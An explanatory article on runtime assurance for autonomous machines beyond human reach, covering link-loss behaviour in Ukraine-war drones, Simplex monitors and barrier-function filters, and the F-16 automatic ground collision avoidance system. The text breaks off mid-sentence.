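# Runtime assurance and onboard limits for autonomous systems beyond human reach

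## Why machines out of reach need limits they carry themselves

Runtime assurance is the practice of keeping a system safe during operation by checking its behaviour and overriding it when needed, instead of proving the system correct beforehand. Engineers apply it to aircraft, road vehicles, walking robots and spacecraft. It matters most for machines that no person can watch or stop, because anything that restrains such a machine must be on board. An onboard limit is a restriction on place, time, target or manner of movement that the machine carries and enforces itself. It has become harder to determine how far such limits can replace human supervision, now that many controllers are trained and contain no rules written by a programmer.

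In the war in Ukraine, drones with a function that crews call target lock can finish an attack after losing contact with the operator. The operator picks out a vehicle on the drone's video feed and marks it, and the drone's guidance software then uses the camera to stay on course towards it. If Russian jamming cuts the video or the command channel, the drone carries on and strikes what the operator marked. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, relaying a Business Insider report in August 2026, described target lock as common on Ukrainian drones. The report's main source was Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. A pilot with the callsign Mex gave a similar account in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), saying that his crew could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank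 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance.

The time a drone flies alone can be estimated for one model, the Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy. According to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, its cameras can acquire a target from 300 to 500 metres on average, and Euromaidan Press gives its dive speed as 200 to 300 kilometres per hour. At those distances and speeds, it takes roughly four to nine seconds from lock to impact. If the link fails just after lock, nobody can call off the strike. Militarnyi also mentions reports of misses when the automatic lock failed to account for small obstacles.

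Accounts of the Hornet disagree on who chooses the target. Business Insider reports that a person does. George Barros, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told France 24 that the Hornet can select a truck or an armoured vehicle by itself, with no connection to the pilot. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* carries the interview. Perhaps the two men are describing different software versions, or one is describing what the drone can do and the other what crews let it do. Zhluktenko's wording doesn't rule out some autonomous targeting, since he said only that fielded systems keep a human in the loop "to a significant degree".

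A drone can also be designed to abandon its strike when the link breaks. The Blaze, an interceptor drone built by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, also locks on to its target with onboard software, but a person confirms each engagement, and the drone destroys itself if it loses the link. The obvious drawback in a war is that a jammer can bring down interceptors without firing at them. A drone that keeps following its locked target avoids this problem, but nobody can abort the strike once the link is lost. In both designs, someone decided before launch what the drone would do if it lost contact.

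### Lost links, distance and speed

Communications denial is the loss of the link to human operators, and it has several causes. The hostile cause is jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the signal with a stronger one. Ukrainian crews fly most of their mid-range strikes over SpaceX's Starlink satellite network, which they had considered largely immune to jamming. A Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*, describes a Russian jammer that destabilises the connection over about 20 square kilometres. A circle of that area is about five kilometres across, and a Hornet drone at cruising speed needs about three minutes to cross it.

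Other links fail without enemy action. Hills and the curve of the earth block the radio path to a low-flying drone. Sea water absorbs most radio waves within metres, so undersea vehicles must communicate by sound, which carries little data. Zhluktenko said a Hornet's antenna can lose the satellite in a steep dive or a hard manoeuvre. The network's owner can also cause problems. In October, Militarnyi's *Signal Lost at 161 km/h* (2026) reported that Starlink's speed restrictions inside Ukraine were hampering jet-powered interceptor drones.

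Operators may also choose to keep a machine silent, because transmissions reveal its position. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes Russian Molniya drones that carried cameras but no antenna. On 6 July 2026, about six of them attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe an operator programmed the general destination and an onboard minicomputer, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, picked the final target.

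Crews can plan for losing contact because of water or deliberate radio silence, since both are known before launch. Jamming is harder to plan for because the jammer's operator chooses when it happens, and will choose the worst moment. To avoid jamming, some units now use fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a trailing cable instead of by radio. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that these make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. However, a person can control them only within the length of the cable.

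Distance puts a machine out of reach even when the radio works. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, a signal took about eleven minutes to reach Earth and the descent took about seven, so the descent was over before controllers learned that it had begun.

Speed can also put a machine out of human reach, even when people are nearby. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in an F-16 fighter in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, saw the dive and radioed three times for him to recover, but he could not respond. An automatic system pulled the aircraft up at about the moment of the third call.

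### Why testing a learned policy leaves gaps

A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that is trained rather than written by hand as rules. It turns sensor readings into actions using many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs score well on examples or in simulation. In hand-written code, an engineer can look up the line that governs what happens below a certain altitude, but the weights contain no such line, so engineers usually run the policy to find out what it does.

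Nobody can test a vision system on every possible image. A grey-scale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take more than $10^{24000}$ forms. Most of those are static that no camera will ever record, but nobody can list the images that a camera will record, and correct behaviour on two similar scenes does not guarantee it on a third.

Accumulating operating hours is a limited way to show that a system is safe. Hobbs and colleagues explain that commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at around one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To rule out a rate above $10^{-9}$ with 95% confidence, testers therefore need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying. They can share the hours among many aircraft,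 but the calculation still assumes that test conditions resemble service conditions. In war, the other side tries to make them differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Zaporizhzhia's defences now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition.

The drone in the same strike never reached the target it had selected. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Even a perfect score on a test of recognising propane tanks would not have predicted this failure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely in unforeseen conditions. Information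 and assumptions get lost on the way from sensor to perception to plan to movement. The paper also finds that formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof, scales badly when engineers apply it directly to large networks.

Runtime assurance pairs an unproven learned policy with a monitor, which hands control to a simpler fallback controller when the policy is heading toward an unsafe state. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a great advantage because the safety mechanism does not become harder to check as the main controller grows more complex. They caution that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system but does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller to begin with.

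### What people outside the machine do

External oversight means that people or systems outside the machine can observe it, stop it, correct it and answer for it. An onboard limit takes over some of these jobs far better than others.

Of a human supervisor's jobs, stopping the machine is the one an onboard system can best take over. The F-16's system did it faster than any radio call could. But people near a machine have a last resort that they lose when it is out of reach. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that crews of automatic missile defences can walk up to the weapon and disable it by hand if it doesn't respond to their commands.

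An operator's ability to notice the unexpected is hard to transfer to an onboard monitor, which checks only the conditions its designers thought of. An operator who sees an ambulance pull up beside the marked truck can react even if nobody wrote a rule about ambulances.

Operators need a link to change a machine's instructions, but a slow one is enough. According to an estimate in the CNAS talk, a person could approve new targets over a connection as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem. Without a connection, news of a ceasefire agreed after launch cannot reach the weapon. A time limit might happen to end the mission early enough, but it cannot redirect the weapon.

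Learning from errors depends on records, and a one-way drone usually destroys its own. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), argues that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard for armies to review an attack or check whether it was lawful. His main example supports this. A Ukrainian drone developer claims that ten drones cut their links and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, but the claim surfaced two years later and Kyiv has not confirmed it. The Zaporizhzhia strike did leave evidence, because some drones failed to explode and their minicomputers were unencrypted. But the Ukrainians collected that evidence, and the people who most needed to learn from the error were on the Russian side.

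Responsibility does not transfer to the machine. Mako asks whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state is responsible when a weapon selects its own target, and finds no clear answer. An onboard limit can at least help establish who is responsible, if there is a record of who set the limit and who launched the machine.

### The kinds of onboard limit

Limits on motion keep the machine from making dangerous movements, such as flying into the ground or too close to another aircraft. A limit on place is usually a geofence, a boundary that the machine must not cross. The machine checks its estimated position against the boundary, and the estimate can be wrong. Limits on time confine action to a set period. Limits on target use a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. For the drones over Zaporizhzhia, the profile apparently included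 the look of a propane tank. States have argued for years over which restrictions the law should impose on autonomous weapons.

The remaining kind of limit disables the machine, either by destroying it (self-destruction) or by leaving it inert when a necessary part, such as a battery, runs out (self-deactivation). A dying battery needs no software or sensor, which makes it one of the few limits that a clever controller cannot easily get around. But it is crude, because the device stays dangerous until the battery is flat.

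### Five questions to ask of any limit

1. Can the harm be written as a measurable condition? Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. Subtract 30 from the distance between the two, and the result must never fall below zero. Nobody has a comparable formula for "do not attack civilians".

2. Can the monitor observe that condition? It works from measurements, and an enemy may tamper with them. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in radio networks, argues that existing guarantees assume the monitor's errors to be zero or random. Random errors make a monitor wrong some of the time. Deliberate corruption can leave it unable to work out whether to switch at all.

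3. Is the monitor independent of what it checks? Hobbs and colleagues want a safety mechanism that works whatever the main controller looks like inside. That does not make its inputs independent. If one camera both steers a drone and confirms its target, dirt on the lens defeats the check along with the steering.

4. Is there a safe fallback? A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit. An armed drone four seconds from impact has poorer choices, because the explosive will come down somewhere.

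5. Who can change the limit? F-16 pilots can turn their system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this helped them to trust it. Software limits can also change from afar. Mako warns that an update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after an army has accepted it, while the rules for buying and reviewing weapons assume hardware that stays the same. Sometimes the answer is an outsider: the speed restriction that hampers Ukraine's jet interceptors belongs to Starlink, and the crews who fly them cannot lift it.

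## How a simple controller can guard a complex one

The Simplex architecture is a well-known form of runtime assurance in which a monitor switches between an unproven main controller and a simple fallback. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) described Simplex more broadly, as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still chose Simplex as the runtime layer in their plan for machines that use large general-purpose AI models.

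Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), illustrated the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The computer runs the fast program first but lets it only rearrange items, not add, delete or alter them. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

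Steering commands are harder to check because there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Sha's solution is to check the state a command would put the machine in. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the command is allowed, even though nobody knows whether it was a good one. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the 747 laws can handle.

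A manufacturer could instead write several complex controllers and let them vote. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, explains why this can be less reliable than writing one. The slides model the chance that software runs for a time $t$ without failing as $R = e^{-kCt/E}$, where $C$ is its complexity, $E$ the effort that went into it and $k$ a constant. Suppose one controller has a 90% chance of completing a mission if it gets all the available effort. If three versions split that effort equally, each has a chance of $0.9^3$, or about 73%, and a majority of them works only 82% of the time, even if they never share a bug. A backup with a tenth of the complexity and half the effort works 98% of the time. The formula rests on postulates, not data, but it shows why Sha wanted a backup that meets only the critical requirement.

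### The switching rule and its proof

Let $x$ be the machine's state, the numbers that describe its situation, such as position and speed. Let $A$ be the set of allowed states, which are those that currently violate no safety condition. Even in an allowed state, a violation may already be unavoidable. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. The recoverable set $S$ is the part of $A$ from which the fallback controller can keep the machine in $A$ indefinitely. A machine in $S$ therefore stays in $S$ as long as the fallback controls it.

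At each time step $i$, the monitor works as follows:

1. It reads the state $x_i$ and the command $u_i$ that the main controller proposes.
2. It predicts the next state, $x' = F(x_i, u_i)$, using a model $F$ of how the machine moves.
3. If $x'$ lies in $S$, it passes $u_i$ on.
4. If $x'$ lies outside $S$, it discards $u_i$ and applies the fallback's command.

The safety proof is an induction over time steps. Suppose the machine is in $S$ at step $i$. If the monitor passes the main controller's command, the next state is in $S$, because the monitor checks this before passing the command. If the fallback acts, the next state is in $S$ because the fallback never leaves it. So a machine that starts in $S$ remains in $S$, and therefore in $A$, at every later step. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so it holds whether that controller is a neural network or a student pilot.

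It does rely on a number of assumptions:

- **Starting point.** The machine is in a recoverable state when the monitor takes up its work.
- **Model.** $F$ predicts the motion correctly, or errs by no more than a known amount for which the designers have left a margin.
- **State estimate.** The sensors report the true state, again to within a known error.
- **Timing.** The check and the switch finish within one time step. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that graphics processors run neural networks quickly on average but with very variable delays. In their design, the monitor can switch to the fallback when the network's answer is late.
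- **Hardware and isolation.** The sensors, computer and brakes work, and the main controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback. Nesti and colleagues run the network under Linux and the safety functions in a separate compartment of the same chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides up the hardware, keeps the two apart.
- **Fallback.** The fallback works from every state in $S$, including those that nobody tried.
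- **Gaps between checks.** The machine does not leave $A$ and come back between one step and the next.

Software can do some of the work of building the monitor. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explains how to extract a monitor automatically from a mathematical model of the permitted control actions. Users typically still supply the fallback, although a solver can sometimes generate the fallback's actions.

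### A vehicle, a wall and a wrong speed reading

A vehicle approaches a wall at $v = 20$ m/s. It can accelerate at $a = 3$ m/s² and brake at $b = 5$ m/s², and the monitor checks it every $T = 0.1$ s. The fallback is full braking, which stops the vehicle in $v^2/2b$, or 40 m. A state is therefore recoverable if the distance $d$ to the wall is at least $v^2/2b$.

The monitor cannot wait until 40 m, because any command it passes runs for a tenth of a second before the next check. In the worst case the vehicle accelerates throughout that time and brakes only afterwards, from a higher speed:

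$$d_{\text{switch}} = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} = 2 + 0.015 + 41.209 \approx 43.2 \text{ m}$$

At any shorter distance, the monitor rejects full acceleration and brakes.

If the true speed is 25 m/s but the sensor still reads 20, the same formula gives 66.5 m for the true speed, but the monitor uses the sensor reading and allows acceleration until the wall is 43.2 m away. Even if the brakes come on at exactly that point, the vehicle hits the wall at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. The computer correctly applied a correct switching rule, so checking the software would not have revealed the problem. A wrong model is similarly dangerous. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the vehicle needs 53.5 m, even with a perfect speed reading.

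Designers can guard against an error of known size by assuming it is always at its largest. If the sensor may read up to 5 m/s low, the monitor has to brake at 66.5 m whenever the sensor reads 20 m/s. Most of the time the reading is accurate and the vehicle brakes 23 m earlier than it needs to. This margin may not be enough against an attacker who can feed the sensor false readings, because the error could then exceed 5 m/s.

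### Trimming commands instead of replacing them

A Simplex monitor either passes a command or rejects it, so the vehicle can go from full acceleration to full braking in an instant. A gentler alternative is a filter that changes each command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues present this filter for machines whose motion has the form $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state $x$ changes, $f(x)$ is the part of that rate that doesn't depend on the command $u$, and $g(x)$ converts the command into its effect on the rate.

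The designer first finds a barrier function $h(x)$, which is zero or positive in the states that the filter is to protect and negative everywhere else. To keep $h$ from dropping below zero, the filter accepts only commands that satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ measures how $h$ responds to a small change in each part of the state, so the first term is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$. The designer also chooses $\alpha$, an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary, $\alpha(h)$ is large and $h$ may fall quickly. On the boundary it is zero and $h$ may not fall at all. Among the acceptable commands, the filter picks the one nearest to what the main controller asked for:

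$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality above}$$

Here, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the main controller's command, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the motors and brakes, $U$ is the set of commands the machine can physically carry out, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ measures the distance between two commands. Because the inequality is linear in $u$, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can usually solve fast enough to do so at every control step.

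For the vehicle and the wall, a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/2b$, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. With $\alpha(h) = h/2$, the inequality reduces to $u \le 5\,(h/2v - 1)$. Suppose the main controller commands the full 3 m/s² at a speed of 20 m/s. The filter reduces this to 2.5 m/s² at 100 m from the wall and to zero at 80 m. At 60 m it brakes at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m at the full 5 m/s². The ride is smoother than under Simplex, but the filter starts to intervene at 104 m, whereas a Simplex monitor would not intervene until 43 m. A steeper function, $\alpha(h) = 2h$, delays the first intervention to 56 m and makes it more abrupt. A computer that updates its commands only every 0.1 s needs a small extra margin.

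The method works only if, in every state where $h$ is zero or positive, some available command satisfies the inequality. For the vehicle, full braking always does. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that finding a suitable $h$ for complicated machines with limited motors is still an open problem. Hobbs and colleagues count the absence of chattering, the rapid flipping between commands that wears out motors, as an advantage of filters over Simplex. Jäger and colleagues instead list chattering among the filters' faults, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off. Both may be right, since the case for smoothness assumes noise-free state measurements and real sensors are noisy.

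### Checking the fallback's plan as the machine runs

The vehicle's recoverable set took one line of algebra to work out, but for a complex machine the calculation can be intractable or produce a set much smaller than the true one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that instead simulates the fallback from the predicted state and checks that the path stays within $A$ and ends somewhere engineers already know to be safe, such as a standstill or a circling pattern. Longer simulations reach more states but are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

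Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, dropped the requirement to trust the fallback. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the fallback extends it into a complete plan. The monitor simulates the plan and, if it keeps the machine safe permanently, stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command of the previously stored plan. The first stored plan is safe, and only another safe plan can replace it, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. Engineers must still trust the monitor, its model and the first plan.

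A monitor that rejected every plan would also be safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved in a second theorem that the main controller keeps full control if its commands never lead to an unrecoverable state, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

They tested the design in simulation on groups of F-16s that start around the edge of a circle, all heading for the centre. The main controller sends each aircraft straight across, which would make them collide in the middle. For the fallback, the researchers used neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft at a time. The monitor enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near miss. The smallest separations were:

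| Aircraft | Networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the group of four, the monitor had an advantage besides safety. It interfered only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required, whereas the networks alone kept the aircraft far apart by sending them on wide detours. The group of 15 settled into a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

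The 15 simulated aircraft cleared the limit by six inches, a margin that was possible only because they moved exactly as the monitor's model predicted. Computing speed is also a concern. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the monitor chose a new course every two seconds. At that rate, a single processor can simulate only about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft between decisions, but a plan must run until all of them are flying away from one another. A real formation would probably need a processor for each aircraft. The same team also accounted for sensor error by having a monitor simulate a range of possible states at once, which took about 1.5 milliseconds for seven simple robots.

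### Returning control to the main controller

Once the fallback has removed the danger, the monitor needs a rule for when to hand control back. The simplest rule is to do so as soon as the main controller's command passes the check again, but this works badly in the braking example. The monitor applies the brakes 43.2 m from the wall, and a tenth of a second later the vehicle is 41.2 m away, moving at 19.5 m/s. Full acceleration then just passes the check, so the vehicle speeds up for a tenth of a second before it has to brake again.

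Hobbs and colleagues call this rule unlatched. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a human decision. The F-16's ground-collision system, for instance, holds its manoeuvre until the path ahead is clear. Besides abruptness, another reason for latching is that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable, as Nesti and colleagues warn. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the machine is back in a small region around its intended path, where they can show that the fallback always reduces the error. The monitor can be set to wait until the machine is deeper in this region before switching, but in their tests the extra depth made no consistent difference.

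### Choosing among several fallbacks

With only one fallback, the main controller must keep the system inside that fallback's recoverable set. With several fallbacks, the monitor can pass a command if any one of them could recover. Jäger and colleagues built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path along a pavement. One fallback drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and recovered faster. The monitor could begin a recovery with the slower fallback and switch to the faster one as the error shrank.

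In a simulation where the robot moved exactly as the model predicted, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than a metre from its path. With both fallbacks available, the monitor intervened after the robot had drifted an average of 44 cm, compared with 41 cm with only the slow fallback and 39 cm with only the fast one.

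The real robot did much worse at first. In the simulation, the monitor had looked only one step of 0.05 s ahead. With the same setting on the pavement, steering faults took the robot as far as 11.4 m off its path, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip. When the monitor looked ten steps ahead, each fallback alone kept the robot within a metre, but with both available the robot exceeded that limit three times, after switches to the faster one. Only a look-ahead of 15 steps worked in every test. A second fallback enlarges the recoverable set in theory, but each extra switch is another point where an error in the model can cause a violation. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, well within the 50 available.

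A monitor can also simulate all its fallbacks in parallel and choose the best. However, *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that even if a simulation shows that a fallback is safe for the next few seconds, there may be no safe choice at the next step. A safe choice is guaranteed only if the fallback ends in a state where the machine can remain safely, such as a standstill, and the surroundings do not change. Some machines, including certain spacecraft and boats, cannot easily reach such a state.

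A humanoid robot in the middle of an acrobatic move has only imperfect fallbacks. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) lets the monitor either break off the move or make the robot fall in a way that protects its head. A monitor that always used the protective fall made the robot fall more often than it did with no monitor. With both options, the robot's head touched the ground in only 1.6% of runs.

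### The cost of caution

Every safety margin in these designs restricts the main controller. The humanoid completed 62.1% of its moves without a monitor and 59.6% with one, which seems an acceptable loss for fewer blows to the head. The delivery robot lost more, because with the 15-step look-ahead it never strayed more than 0.7 m and so left unused nearly a third of the width its safety rule allowed. That hardly matters on a pavement, but in a narrow doorway a monitor with such a margin might hand control to the fallback so often that the main controller would seldom drive.

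How cautious a monitor should be depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed dangers. Hobbs and colleagues compare a collision-avoidance system with lift doors. Lift doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, since a false alarm delays passengers by a few seconds and they can take the stairs. If an aircraft pulls up unnecessarily, it interrupts its mission, and the pilot may respond by turning the system off. Making the monitor more sensitive can therefore leave the aircraft less safe.

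A machine can also fail its mission without any false alarms. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most runtime filters for cars check local matters, such as whether the next manoeuvre avoids collisions and stays on the road. They do not check whether the car can still pass its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within its budget. A car could make a long series of safe detours and run out of charge before it arrives.

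## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over the controls of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. It pulled the unconscious student out of his dive in 2016, and it is probably the best-documented monitor in military service. The main controller is a human pilot, who does the complicated flying. The software that keeps track of the ground is simple enough for engineers to inspect, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning.

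Automatic ground collision avoidance prevents what aviators call controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to this type of accident. Hard manoeuvres are one reason because, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) explains, they can make pilots pass out or lose their sense of direction. Although such a pilot is on board, they are as hard to reach as a drone whose control signal is jammed.

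Earlier systems only gave warnings. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that the old one raised false alarms and usually reacted late or very low. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb et al., 2011) argued that accident rates would not fall much further until a system could take control, fly the aircraft out of danger and hand it back. The 2016 dive supports this argument, because the student was unconscious and could not respond to the cockpit warnings. According to Hobbs and colleagues, these called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000.

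### Predicting the pull-up

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS stores a digital map of terrain heights and uses GPS to locate the aircraft on it. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its escape at that moment. The escape is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up, in which the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. The aircraft rolls first because lift acts towards its top, which faces the ground when the aircraft is upside down.

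The pilot keeps control as long as the predicted path of an avoidance manoeuvre clears the terrain by a set margin. When that path touches the margin, the software flies the manoeuvre, then returns control once the way ahead is clear. This follows the Simplex switching rule, with a simulation of the fallback determining when to switch.

A simple calculation shows why the trigger has to be a predicted path and not a fixed altitude. If the aircraft keeps a constant speed $v$ while it pulls out of a dive at angle $\gamma$, the height it loses is

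$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $n$ is the load factor, here 5. Take a speed of 210 m/s, or about 410 knots, and allow one second for the roll, during which the dive continues. The aircraft then needs about 180 feet of height to recover from a 10-degree dive, 830 feet from a 30-degree dive and 2,330 feet from a 60-degree dive, before any margin. A monitor that always acted at 2,330 feet would constantly interrupt pilots training at low level. One that always acted at 180 feet would be useless in a steep dive.

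A crash in April 2018 offers a rough check on these figures. A pilot with the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, blacked out in a descending half-loop over Nevada. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, no safe recovery was possible below 2,300 feet at his dive angle of about 60 degrees. His jet was descending at 38,500 feet per minute and passed that height less than two seconds after he stopped moving the controls. A safety officer on the ground radioed him to recover just as the aircraft hit. The board's findings on the cause concern the blackout, not Auto GCAS.

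### Tests, fielding and saves

Auto GCAS took a long time to reach the fleet. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research by the company, the Air Force and NASA, including flight tests on a two-seat F-16D from 2009. The tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The final flight crossed Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that the crew flew low among the peaks to check for unnecessary interventions, and flew the profiles of typical F-16 accidents to check that the system would intervene when needed.

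The Air Force fielded the system in September 2014 on later F-16s, whose digital flight-control computers needed mainly new software to run it. More than 600 aircraft had it by 2016, and the F-35 followed in 2019. The F-16 version is still being upgraded, according to a caption by Teichmann (2026) in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit its F-16s with a system that takes over even if the pilot is unconscious, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

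*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* gives the highest count of saves, 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by 2023. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites an earlier projection that the system would save nine pilots, 11 aircraft and $400 million over the rest of the F-16's service life. Both counts at least match the projections for pilots and aircraft, and on the higher count the system exceeded both within about nine years.

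Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when the pilot was awake and might still have pulled up in time. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain is an estimate, and the number of saves cannot confirm it because that count leaves out the crashes that still happened.

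If the 1,670 test pull-ups were independent trials, zero failures means with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than one in about 560 emergencies. This is far from one in a billion, but emergencies are rare, so the results are stronger evidence than they may look. Test crews could also create emergencies on purpose, more than ten times per flight hour, while the fleet, with 12 rescues in nine years, would take over a thousand years to produce 1,670 real ones. However, because the crews chose the emergencies, the results cover only the kinds of accident they thought to test.

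### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because rescues are so rare that even occasional false alarms would far outnumber them, and many pilots would then switch the system off. Suppose that 600 jets each fly 200 hours a year. With 12 rescues in nine years, there is one about every 90,000 flight hours. If the system also pulled up without cause once every 1,000 hours, pilots would experience 90 false alarms for each rescue.

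A false alarm can also cause an accident, because a sudden 5g pull is dangerous when another aircraft is close above. False alarms can happen at any moment of any flight, while a missed rescue can happen only in the rare moments when a pilot needs one. The system therefore runs hardware and software checks before it acts on a request to manoeuvre.

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* defines a nuisance as an intervention that is unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive, and sets two conditions for a nuisance-free recovery. The aircraft must pull as hard as its limits allow, and the lowest point of its path must just touch the edge of the protected zone above the ground. If the aircraft clears that zone with height to spare, or could have pulled harder, the system intervened earlier than it needed to.

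Auto GCAS therefore waits until a human pilot would already have pulled up. An alert pilot flying low through a valley should never notice it, because he will turn or climb first. But starting a recovery at the last moment leaves little room for errors in the map, the aircraft's position or the predicted path.

### A fatal crash with the system inactive

Hobbs and colleagues list several conditions in which Auto GCAS does not act: when a subsystem it relies on has failed, during air-to-air refuelling, during landing, at low speed, and at a high angle of attack (when the nose points well above the direction of travel). During refuelling, a pull-up could drive the fighter into the tanker. The limits on speed and angle of attack relate to lift, which grows with the square of speed. An aircraft needs about 2.2 times its minimum speed for level flight to pull 5g, so below that speed it cannot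 perform the standard escape manoeuvre.

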